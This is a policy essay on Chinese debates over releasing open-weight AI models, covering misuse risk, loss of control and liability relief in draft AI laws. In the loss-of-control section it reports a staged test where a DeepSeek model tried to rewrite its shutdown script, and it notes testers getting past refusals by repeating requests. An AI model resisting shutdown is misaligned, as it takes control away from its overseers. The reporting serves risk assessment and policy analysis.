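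### Chemical and biological weapons

Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua professor who joined the London scientists' meeting, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium", according to AI Safety in China. This rating isn't a probability, and it concerns AI in general, like most of the scientists' warnings.

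Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, says a model would reduce the skill a terrorist group needs for a dangerous experiment, rather than suddenly give it a new kind of weapon. The model does this by condensing expert knowledge and bringing together scattered information. Open weights increase the danger, she argues, because users can first remove the training that makes the model refuse. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, also warns that fine-tuned models with their safety training removed could make biological terrorism easier.

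Xiao Qian relies mostly on Western evidence. She cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 with outside experts, in which the model, without its safeguards, helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than an ordinary search did. These tests measure marginal risk because they compare the model with what people already had. She also cites a December 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers questioned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and got fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

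Llama is the only one of those models with public weights. The closed models gave the guidance too, so the study gives some support to people who say openness isn't the main problem. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could still tighten their models' safeguards after reading it.

Good advice is also not enough to make a weapon. Xiao Qian notes that a model can help with planning but cannot carry out a synthesis or check that it worked. She adds that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 mainly analyses possible routes to harm instead of documenting cases. Her colleague Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection, calls terrorists' use of language models "scattered and experimental" (零散、实验性). His examples include a fake newsreader who announced responsibility for the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and a chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Neither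 example shows that a downloaded model did something a hosted one would not have done. Sun still thinks the spread of open weights is a risk nobody should ignore, because users can retrain the models for specific tasks.

The case for worrying about biological weapons therefore depends on how bad an attack would be. Suppose that a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in 100,000 (both numbers are invented). The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, which is high for a single release. No test could detect such a small change in probability, so it is hard for either side to prove its case with evidence. Huang Li, one of the stricter Chinese scholars, would bar the release of weights that could help someone make such weapons.

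Chinese institutions have paid uneven attention to CBRN risks from AI. CAICT's report of November 2025 left them out, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. Three days later the government issued a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention AI. The government may have singled out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator was flagging risks from AI in biology as well.

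### Loss of control

Open weights could contribute to loss of control even if every user means well. Thousands of people can give a downloaded model tools, money and long tasks, and nobody would monitor most of this use. Some will fine-tune the model for their business and accidentally weaken the training that makes it accept correction. If a copy then starts to resist being switched off, the developer can't shut it down remotely.

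Openness may matter less for loss of control than for misuse. A model that anyone can download would gain little by copying itself to another computer to escape its owners, which is the scenario that people worried about loss of control often imagine. The most capable systems are also the most likely to escape control, and a company has them on its own machines before it publishes anything, so an accident could happen there before any release.

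CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 report. It based the ranking on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity and low on the other two. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked slightly higher, at medium, because they are common, though much less serious. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

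The ranking is reasonable for a ministry deciding what to work on this year. It is less suitable for deciding whether to publish weights, because the copies will still exist after the near term, and people may have made them more capable by then.

In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and model self-awareness. The first results that year were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe tasks. AI Safety in China pointed out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded benchmark.

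Concordia AI tracks these risks more regularly, through a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first edition of its monitoring found that risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

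These trends are worrying, but a severalfold rise in an index doesn't mean that a disaster has become several times more likely. Concordia AI had also launched a new version of the platform in July, and a change in the tests can move an index even if the models stay the same. The platform covers both open and closed models, so its figures measure how risky the models are but don't show how much publishing their weights adds to the risk. The May finding is also less reassuring for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove the improved safeguards from open models.

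Concordia AI's shutdown test, which ChinaTechNews reported, is more useful on that point. The provider's guardrails prevented about 70% of the DeepSeek model's attempts to rewrite its shutdown script, and someone who downloads the model runs it without those guardrails. But the test was staged, and a model that interferes with a script is far from one that people cannot stop.

Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Model Law, wants the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. Such an order could stop future releases but could not recall weights that had already been released.

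### How much a release adds

Xiao Qian thinks the dispute over open and closed models is often too simple. She accepts that open weights make misuse easier, make it harder to see who is doing what, and spread faster than rules can follow. But closed models concentrate power in a few companies and don't put an end to misuse either. She concludes that the risk is "shaped, not determined" (塑造的，而非决定性的), by which she means that it comes from the fast and uncontrolled spread of certain dangerous abilities and not from openness itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI devoted an essay to the same balance of risks and benefits in September, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*

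The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm that the release adds. Suppose someone wants to cause a harm of size *H*, and their chance of success is *p*₀ if the weights stay private and *p*₁ if the company publishes them. The release then adds (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* for that person, and its marginal risk is the sum of these amounts over everyone with such plans. Releasing a dangerous model can therefore have a small marginal risk if *p*₀ is already high, or if hardly anyone can use the model well enough to raise their chance of success.

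The Zhipu engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed gave both of these reasons, saying that few people have the hardware to do much harm with the largest Chinese models, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models.

Webster adds that a threat depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, but a skilled security team with enormous computing resources had been working with it. He is unsure whether anyone has the skills, computers and desire to attack China and lacks only a better open model, writing "Maybe and maybe not".

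The engineer's argument is quite limited because it concerns only China's national security. A gang that uses a Chinese model to lock up a hospital's computers in Brazil harms the hospital without threatening the Chinese state. Webster thinks Beijing might still care about such a case because a catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, and he recalls the accusations over Covid.

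The existence of stronger American models also matters less to a criminal than to a government. Anthropic first limited Mythos to organisations it trusted and later made a less capable version for the public. If a gang can't get the full model, the relevant comparison for a new open release is the best model the gang can already use without interference, which will often be an earlier open one.

However, if every developer compares its new model only with the last open release, increases that each look small can add up to a large one. Kimi K3 got six steps further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which may seem tolerable. Two more increases of that size would take an open model to step 29, slightly beyond the best American models in the same test. DeepSeek's December policy partly avoids this problem by comparing each candidate with the leading closed models as well as the strongest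 downloadable one.

### Will computing power keep attackers out?

Hardware is a real barrier to running the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the weights alone need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has.

An attacker doesn't have to buy the machines, though. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a run of Kimi K3 cost as much as one with the Anthropic models, the ten attempts that produced one complete attack would cost $850.

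These are prices for hosted services, where the provider could in principle notice the attack. But any company with enough hardware can host an open model, including one that does little to monitor its customers. DeepSeek V4-Pro itself occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times. The model is very cheap to use but less capable as an attacker, since it did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier.

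Smaller models weaken the barrier further. In August, Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) described a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that outperformed most top Western models and was small enough to run on cheaper hardware. General performance is not a measure of how well a model can attack networks. But developers commonly train small models on the answers of large ones, and skills that needed a data centre one year may later need only a good workstation. The engineer's argument will therefore get weaker with time.

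The argument is also much stronger for some harms than for others. A campaign against thousands of companies may need many copies of a model running continuously. Someone who wants advice on a pathogen needs only a few long conversations, and could rent a machine for an afternoon to have them. They would still need laboratory skills and materials, but a lack of computing power would not stop them.

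### How much warning a follower gets

Several Chinese experts gave Webster another reason not to worry. They said that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, including by escaping control, the Americans will probably find out first because their models are more advanced. China could then block its own upcoming releases, or, if it could see which countermeasures worked in the United States, it might only need to require those.

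How much time this gives depends on how far behind the Chinese models are. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American computing power and was therefore two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. Webster says the usual Silicon Valley estimate is about six months. The follower argument depends on the lag in dangerous abilities, which UK AISI measured for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer network attacks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

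A few months' difference in the lag can determine whether Chinese officials agree on a rule before the weights are released. Suppose it takes three months to recognise a new danger in an American model and another three for the officials to agree on a rule. If the lag is ten months, they finish four months before a Chinese company can publish a model with the same ability, but if it is four months, the weights have already been out for two. The lag could grow again. UK AISI said its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

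The follower argument has a weakness that would remain even if the lag were longer. The leading American models are closed, so experience with them gives little warning of dangers that come from publishing weights, such as thousands of altered copies that nobody supervises. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models in the world, so if a new danger of that kind appears, it may well be in one of theirs.

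Chinese models may also stop trailing American ones. Within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend (user interface) coding, which The Wire China called a first for a Chinese model. A week later, the British and American testers found it far behind on exploits. But if a Chinese open model took the lead in hacking or biology, there would be no American experience to learn from and no stronger model to point to. Most of the harm the model made possible would then count as marginal risk.

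Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, see no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but they think a jump in capability could change that quickly. Somebody would have to notice such a jump, and Liao and Zhang say that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track how they spread. CNAS warns that officials will sometimes misjudge a model because they lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities.

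## How legal scholars would relieve open-source developers of liability

Chinese law has no special rules for deciding who pays when an open-source AI model causes injury or financial loss, so the outcome in court is uncertain. Many legal scholars fear that this uncertainty will discourage developers from publishing their models. The two best-known unofficial drafts of an AI law would both protect open-source developers from some claims, but on very different terms, and the differences matter most for the strongest models.

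### What a developer could owe today

Under the fault liability rules in China's Civil Code, people who carelessly harm someone generally have to compensate them, and the injured person normally has to prove the carelessness. Product liability is stricter, because the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. It is unclear whether model weights count as a product. The Product Quality Law covers goods made for sale, which seems to exclude weights that are free to download, but a court might treat the model as a component of an app that somebody sold.

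Even a careful developer may have reason to fear a fault rule, because nobody has settled what care means for a model that strangers will adapt to thousands of purposes. A developer that gives its model away also can't charge for the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms build on a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing a five-million-yuan judgment against the developer. The developer's expected loss is 500,000 yuan a year. A company that sells the model can cover this by adding 500 yuan to each customer's annual price, while a laboratory that gives it away has to absorb the loss or stop publishing.

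Licences offer only partial protection. The MIT License disclaims all liability, but it binds only the firm that accepted it, and an injured customer of that firm has no agreement with the laboratory.

Early case law suggests that liability falls on the firm that adapts a model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling on a platform that offered small add-ons for an image generator. Users had made pictures of the superhero Ultraman, and the court held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement because it served users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific uses, and earned money from the results. None of these reasons applies to a laboratory that only published the original model. However, the case concerned copyright, and a court might reason differently about a physical injury or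 a cyberattack on a hospital.

In March 2025, Zhong Bo, a deputy to the national legislature, submitted a proposal against abuse of intellectual property rights and what he called extortionary litigation. He worried that strict rules requiring prior permission to use training data would hold back innovation.

There is little sign so far that fear of liability has stopped large companies from releasing model weights. Alibaba published hundreds of Qwen models with no relief clause in force. The argument for relief is therefore stronger for universities, start-ups and volunteers, who can't afford a legal department, and it would become stronger if victims began to sue.

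### The Scholars' Draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), known as the Scholars' Draft, contains the broader of the two protections. Article 90 covers foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. A person or firm that builds on one and unlawfully harms others is liable. If the foundation model's provider knew, or should have known, about illegal activity and failed to act, it is jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole amount from either party. The article exempts open-source models from this shared liability.

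The exemption has a sensible basis, since a company cannot cut off people who have already downloaded its weights. But Article 90 sets no conditions. The model doesn't have to be free, and the developer doesn't have to disclose its risks or have a compliance system. Even a developer that actually knows about the illegal use is exempt, although it could still publish a warning, take down its own download page or release a corrected version.

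Article 95 goes further and excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law, along with scientific research and people's use of AI for personal or family affairs. A developer covered by this exclusion would be exempt from the draft's rules on compensation, its duties to assess risks, keep logs and report serious incidents, and its fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

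The draft defines neither "free" nor "open-source". In English, free software can mean software that costs nothing or software that people are free to change. It is also unclear whether models with open weights but secret training data, as leading Chinese models usually have, would qualify. Comparing European, American and Chinese rules in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) points out that the EU's exemption for open-source AI also lacks a precise definition.

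Article 95 already places free and open-source AI outside the law, so that AI doesn't need the exemption in Article 90. Article 90 still has a purpose if it is meant for open-source models that are not free, such as one whose developer charges large companies for a licence.

Neither article gives full immunity. Article 95 only sets out when the draft law would apply, so an injured person could presumably still sue under the Civil Code and try to prove that the developer was careless. The victim would lose the extra help that the draft gives to people harmed by other kinds of AI.

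The draft relies partly on contracts to allocate responsibility. Article 19 encourages open-source projects to make such agreements, and Article 90 requires foundation-model developers to sign contracts or standard terms that cover permitted uses, risk handling and liability. Permissive licences contain almost no terms on permitted uses. In April 2025 Alibaba and a state standards institute suggested that licences for open-source AI might need to be more restrictive than ordinary software licences, depending on the model's capabilities, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. A voluntary national standard on the structure and compatibility of open-source licences had taken effect the month before, China Policy reports.

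### The Model Law, from 2023 to 2026

The first version of the rival Model Law, which DigiChina translated in full as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), gave open-source developers no relief from liability. One sentence encourages open-source platforms and communities, but Article 66 makes developers and providers liable if they fail in their duties and somebody is harmed, unless they can prove they were not at fault. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which helps victims because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested a model.

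A developer that gave its model away would still have counted as a provider, because the draft's definition includes anyone who provides AI to the public, whether or not for commercial purposes. Some of the draft's duties can also be met only by a developer that still controls the model. Article 34 requires developers to suspend or take down a product while a serious problem remains unresolved, and Article 43 requires the makers of foundation models to stop serving developers and providers who seriously break the law. A laboratory could do neither with copies that other people had downloaded, so publishing the weights might by itself have put it in breach.

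CASS issued version 1.1 within weeks. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) describes it as a draft on safety and on how to divide responsibilities. The larger change came in April 2024, when version 2.0 added detail on open source and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Liu Gang, an economist who studies AI development strategy, told the newspaper that the new text clarified businesses' legal boundaries and proposed open-source communities with guidelines for companies. The official record, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), also lists open source among the subjects the drafters addressed.

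Under Version 2.0, people who release some of the modules needed for AI development as free and open source bear no liability if they clearly disclose what the modules do and what safety risks they carry. People who release a complete AI system this way may have their liability reduced or removed if they prove that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

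The word "may" gives the court broad discretion. The condition also depends on standards that officials would have to write or designate, and a compliance system designed for a company the size of Alibaba could be too demanding for the small developers who need relief most.

| Text | Who gets relief | Must the model be free? | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 | Nobody | – | – | Developer must prove it was not at fault |
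| Model Law 2.0, modules | Providers of open-source parts | Yes | Clear disclosure of functions and safety risks | No liability |
| Model Law 2.0, complete AI | Providers of open-source AI | Yes | Compliance system to national standards, plus safety measures | Liability reduced or removed |
| Scholars' Draft, Article 90 | Providers of open-source foundation models | No | None | No shared liability for other people's illegal use |
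| Scholars' Draft, Article 95 | "Free and open-source AI" | Probably | None | The law does not apply |

Version 3.0, which followed in March 2025, defined open-source AI and allowed developers to train open-source models on copyrighted material found online unless the creators opt out. It also had a "safe harbour", a rule that protects companies from copyright liability if they meet certain conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) also put these two copyright rules first. They affect open source considerably because copyright holders are among the people most likely to sue, but they don't affect claims by someone whom a model has physically injured. Concordia AI does not list the general relief clause among the changes, which suggests that version 3.0 kept it.

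The published record of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes the safe harbour as a response to cases where it is uncertain who or what caused the harm. It also mentions tax incentives for small companies and rewards for open source. The law's thirty named drafters include Fu Hongyu of Alibaba. The company would benefit from relief from liability, but it also knows better than most professors what a developer can realistically do.

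In spring 2026 the CASS group announced ten changes for version 4.0, before it had released the full text. According to AI Safety in China, they cover subjects such as AI for science, ownership of AI-generated content and the use of AI in public institutions. The most relevant change here adds duties concerning extreme risks instead of relief from liability. Drafting has continued since then, and Concordia AI reported on expert draft AI laws again on 15 October 2026, so the details of the proposed relief may well change before any of it reaches the legislature.

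### Why the drafters favour relief

Both lead drafters have written journal articles on open source. Zhou Hui published *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models* in 2024, a few months after version 2.0 of his group's draft. Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin published *Legal Safeguards for Responsible Innovation in Open-Source Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Cheung and Wang cite both articles as support for graded regulation, so Zhou, Zhang and He do not think every open model should be treated the same.

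Zhou's and Zhang's groups based their draft clauses mainly on the idea that responsibility should lie with whoever controls how a model is used. A firm that adapts a model chooses what to use it for, decides which customers get it and can stop selling it. The original laboratory can do none of these things after release. The adapting firm also earns money from the product, so it can buy insurance and include the cost in its price.

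There is also an economic argument for relief. The benefits of a free model go mostly to people other than its developer, including competitors, students and companies that would never have paid for it. If the developer receives only a small part of the benefit but is liable for all the harm, it will publish less than would be good for society. Relief corrects this imbalance, as a subsidy might. Under the Model Law, developers of complete systems qualify for relief only if they take precautions.

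The argument from control is persuasive for harms caused by how someone uses a model, but weaker for flaws the model had from the start. Only the laboratory knows what data it trained on and which tests it skipped, so a small firm that fine-tunes the model has hardly any way to find a dangerous gap in it. The laboratory had control over these flaws, so the usual reason for holding a careless party liable applies to it as much as to anyone.

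Zhou and Zhang also co-wrote the 2025 article in *Science*, whose first author was Zhu Yue of Tongji University. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), the article describes a Chinese system with six pillars. One exempts developers from filing a model with the regulator if they publish it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or use it only for academic research. Another is the Internet Courts, which handle disputes over new technology, and a third lets companies introduce products gradually, as with road tests for driverless cars.

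The authors concluded that this system had been notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. They argued that countries need strong institutions to prevent reckless use of frontier AI, and that these institutions require close international cooperation, which in turn requires openness. This is a decent argument for sharing research and safety tests, but it does not show that every company should publish the weights of its strongest model, because governments can cooperate on a model that only a few evaluators can access.

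The filing exemption spares a developer some paperwork before release, but it does not reduce the developer's liability for harm the model causes. A laboratory that lawfully published a model without filing it could still lose a lawsuit and have to compensate a victim. The *Science* article shows that China already treats open source lightly in one respect, and the two drafts would extend that lighter treatment to liability.

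Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, another co-author in *Science*, summarise their approach as incentives first, with risk kept controllable. They blame strict rules for Europe falling further behind. Europe also has less computing power and investment than the United States, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the rules.

### One injury under different rules

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A laboratory publishes a model free of charge. A firm downloads it, fine-tunes it on repair manuals and sells an app that explains how to fix household wiring. The app gives a wrong instruction, and a customer suffers burns that cost 600,000 yuan in treatment and lost wages. The firm has only 200,000 yuan and no insurance. The original model already made this mistake, and the laboratory had recommended the model for home repairs on its website without ever testing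 it on electrical work.

Without relief, the customer sues the firm, which sold the app and will find it hard to avoid liability. The customer can also sue the laboratory, but has to prove that its carelessness caused the burns. If the customer succeeds and the court holds both liable for the whole loss, the firm pays what it has and the laboratory pays the other 400,000 yuan. Version 1.0 of the Model Law would make the case against the laboratory easier, because once the customer has shown that the laboratory failed in a duty, such as safety testing, the laboratory has to prove that it was not at fault.

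Under the Scholars' Draft, the firm is liable as the provider of the app. If the app counts as "critical AI", a category that includes AI with a significant impact on people's lives, the firm has to prove it wasn't at fault. The draft doesn't apply to the laboratory if its model counts as free and open-source. Article 90 makes a foundation-model provider share liability for illegal activity it should have known about, but carelessness in a repair app is not obviously such activity, so the article would hardly matter here even if the model were closed. The customer could still try to sue the laboratory under the Civil Code. If that fails, the customer bears 400,000 yuan of the loss.

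Article 88 allows an AI provider that has paid a victim to recover the money from the product's producer. If the laboratory had sold its model, the firm might use this article to recover the money from the laboratory, but the exclusion of free and open-source AI prevents that.

Under version 2.0 of the Model Law, a court can reduce or remove a laboratory's liability if the laboratory proves that it has a compliance system that meets national standards and that it took suitable measures. If it has done neither, offering the model as a free download does not reduce its liability. A laboratory that advertised its model for home repairs without testing it on them might struggle to show that its measures were suitable.

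| Outcome for a loss of 600,000 yuan | Firm pays | Laboratory pays | Customer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief, laboratory's fault proved | 200,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| No relief, fault not proved | 200,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Relief limits the laboratory to half the loss | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Full relief | 200,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Full relief, firm fully insured | 600,000 (through its insurer) | 0 | 0 |

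Relieving the laboratory of liability hurts victims mainly when the laboratory was provably at fault and the firm is poor, has closed or is out of reach abroad. It makes no difference if the firm can pay in full. It also makes no difference to the customer in the second row, and that outcome may be common because carelessness in training a model is hard to prove.

### If the laboratory also sells hosted access

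Most leading Chinese developers of open models also sell access to them. If a firm builds its app on a laboratory's paid API instead of downloading the model, the laboratory is an ordinary provider of a commercial service and keeps control of the model, so the reasons for relief mostly no longer apply. Under the Scholars' Draft, the laboratory would have to act if it discovered unlawful use, and it would share liability if it should have known about such use and did nothing.

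The laboratory would also have regulatory duties that the free download does not trigger. Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch, according to China Policy. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had gone through this filing. The laboratory might use its terms of service to pass some responsibility to its customers. The terms for Moonshot's Kimi, for example, made users responsible for intellectual property problems with the output, according to Just Security. But such terms, like a licence, do not bind an injured third party.

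The Scholars' Draft does not settle whether a laboratory that also sells hosted access is relieved of liability for harm from a downloaded copy. If "free" describes the file, the laboratory keeps its relief, because the firm that downloaded the weights paid nothing for them. If "free" describes the developer's whole business, the laboratory loses that relief, as do nearly all the companies that publish frontier models. The first reading seems more natural, since selling hosted access gives the laboratory no more control over a downloaded copy.

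The laboratory can learn of defects through its paid service. Suppose that users of the hosted version reported the wiring mistake in March, the laboratory corrected its own servers, and the customer was burned in June by an app built on the old download. The laboratory could no longer claim that the accident was unforeseeable. It still could not repair the copy, but it could have written and posted a warning in an afternoon. A good relief clause would protect it from liability for failing to repair the copy, but not for failing to warn. Article 89 of the Scholars' Draft allows punitive damages (extra payments intended as punishment) against wrongdoers who knew of a serious safety risk and did not take the necessary measures, but Article 95 would exempt the free download from that provision.

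### Victims who can't collect

In the worked case, the burned customer bears the 400,000 yuan that the laboratory saves. This is the main objection to relief, because it seems unfair to leave the cost of harm from open models with someone who had no part in building or selling them.

Insurance could help compensate injured people when the liable firm cannot pay. Article 26 of the Scholars' Draft encourages developers and providers to insure themselves but does not require it, and Article 91 lets injured people claim from the insurer. However, the firms least able to pay damages are often the least likely to buy insurance. A law could make insurance compulsory for companies that sell products built on open models. Premiums would probably be low for a translation tool and high for an app about electrical wiring, so companies selling riskier products would bear more of the cost.

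Insurance for firms would not help the victim of an anonymous criminal. If a gang uses a downloaded model to lock a hospital's computers, there may be no firm to sue and no policy to claim on. The hospital might recover something from the model's developer if it could prove fault, but not if the developer had full relief from liability. It would then get nothing unless the state compensated it, and the Scholars' Draft has no compensation fund for such cases.

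### Gifts that earn money

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the American law scholar Bryan Choi rejects the idea that giving something away should reduce liability for it. He compares relief for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for harm, does not exempt charities from liability when they injure people. Choi thinks openness should not decide liability at all.

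Chinese law is more lenient in some situations toward people who provide something for free. If a private driver gives somebody a free ride and causes an accident, the Civil Code reduces the driver's liability to the passenger, unless the driver acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This rule is a possible precedent for the Model Law's approach, but it supports only modest relief, because it reduces the driver's liability without removing it and applies only to the passenger who accepted the favour. A pedestrian hit by the same car can claim in full. On this analogy, a laboratory should get some relief from claims by the firm that took the free model, but none from claims by that firm's customers.

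Many open releases serve commercial purposes. Cheung and Wang report that a product director at Zhipu said open-sourcing a model makes a company famous while it earns a return through its API and other collaborations. A cloud company may give away a model because people need servers to run it. If the law reduces liability for models that are free to download, companies could keep their models free and charge for related products and services.

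Defenders of relief can answer that the public benefits from a free model whatever the developer's motives, and that courts would have great trouble separating pure gifts from strategic ones. A size threshold would be easier to apply. Moonshot's licence sets an extra condition for very large products, and a law could similarly give automatic relief only to smaller developers and require larger ones to qualify through testing and disclosure.

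### Will developers still test?

Relief also changes a developer's financial incentive to test a model before release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test costs three million yuan and would prevent ten million yuan in harm, of which the developer would have to pay four million under ordinary liability. A developer that considers only its own costs would run the test, because three million is less than four million. With unconditional relief, it would skip the test to save three million, and other people would suffer the ten million yuan in harm.

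This is why the Model Law's conditions are an important advantage over the Scholars' Draft. If relief requires the test, the developer faces the same choice as before and runs it. But this advantage depends on what the national standard requires. If the standard leaves out the test and instead requires paperwork costing one million yuan, the developer will pay for the paperwork and skip the test. The incentive is then as bad as under unconditional relief, and the developer also has a certificate to show in court.

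Companies have reasons besides liability to test their models, such as their reputation and the demands of business customers, but these did not produce strong safeguards in the early DeepSeek models. Just Security cites tests by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek failed to block a single harmful prompt, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86%. DeepSeek had no special relief from liability at the time, so ordinary liability had not produced strong safeguards either, perhaps because it was too remote to influence anyone. That weakens both the claim that relief would ruin incentives and the claim that developers fear being sued.

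### Small projects and frontier models

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft would treat a student who shares a model that sorts photographs of birds the same as a company whose model can attack computer networks, if both models were free and open-source. Relief is easier to defend for the student than for the company, because the student's model could do little harm and even a slight fear of lawsuits might stop the project.

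Some campaigners outside China want stricter liability instead. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability for high-capability models, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The definition of these models takes later fine-tuning into account, so a developer could not avoid liability by publishing a model that becomes dangerous only after somebody else retrains it. A model made and deployed only for a single, well-defined task would be exempt. A defendant could not use the argument that the model acted unexpectedly or by itself as a defence. In the institute's earlier *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) asked the EU to adopt strict liability for general-purpose AI and to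 cover open-source systems, commercial or not.

A Chinese supporter of relief would reply that strict liability could end open release at the frontier, since no company can predict what millions of strangers will do with a model. That is probably right, but people who think such releases are too dangerous would count it as a benefit. Legal theory can't settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about how large the risks described in the previous section are.

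Liability of any kind provides only weak protection against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth 20 billion yuan plans a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing two trillion yuan of damage. The expected damage is two billion yuan, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss from lawsuits is at most 20 million yuan, or 1% of the expected damage. Even strict liability would give it far too little reason to be careful. Relieving developers of liability therefore removes less protection against catastrophes than it seems to. Preventing catastrophes requires something else, and the obvious candidate is a set of duties that apply before the harm occurs.

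### The same drafters on extreme risks

Both drafting groups included some such duties in their earlier texts and have since moved further towards them. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) noted that the expert drafts included special oversight of foundation models and a requirement to align artificial general intelligence with human values. The newer proposals address disaster more explicitly.

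The fourth of the ten changes announced for Model Law 4.0 concerns the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. According to AI Safety in China, developers would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. These duties would apply throughout a model's life and include early warning and emergency response. The sixth change extends them to agents.

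At about the same time, the CUPL group published an article on ten research topics, and state media shared it widely. The group argues that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It counts misuse and loss of control among these risks and wants a legal framework with technical safety standards for frontier AI, warning and emergency procedures, and accountability for extreme risks.

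The two groups have also grown closer. Many of the outside experts CUPL invited to contribute had worked on the Model Law. Zhou Hui and most of the drafters of the Scholars' Draft had already appeared together in a 2024 symposium in Beihang University's social-science journal, whose editors said that the aims and specific rules of an AI law were still in dispute. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou has since rejected the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, although he admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

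Liability relief is compatible with the new duties if the two cover different conduct. A law could protect a laboratory from having to pay damages for what strangers do with its model, since the laboratory cannot control them, and still require it to test the model for dangerous abilities before release and report the results. A laboratory that skipped the required tests would lose its protection. The conditional clause in the Model Law could work this way with little redrafting if the national standards it refers to include tests for extreme risks.

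The Scholars' Draft is much harder to reconcile with the newer demands. Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure its safety, assess it regularly and report the results to the authorities. Article 50 puts the largest foundation models in the critical category, which requires yearly risk assessments and emergency plans. But Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law, including these duties. A company could release the most powerful model in the country as free and open-source and have no obligations under the law, while a rival selling access to a weaker model would have to comply in full. If the CUPL group now wants accountability for extreme risks, it will have to narrow that exemption.

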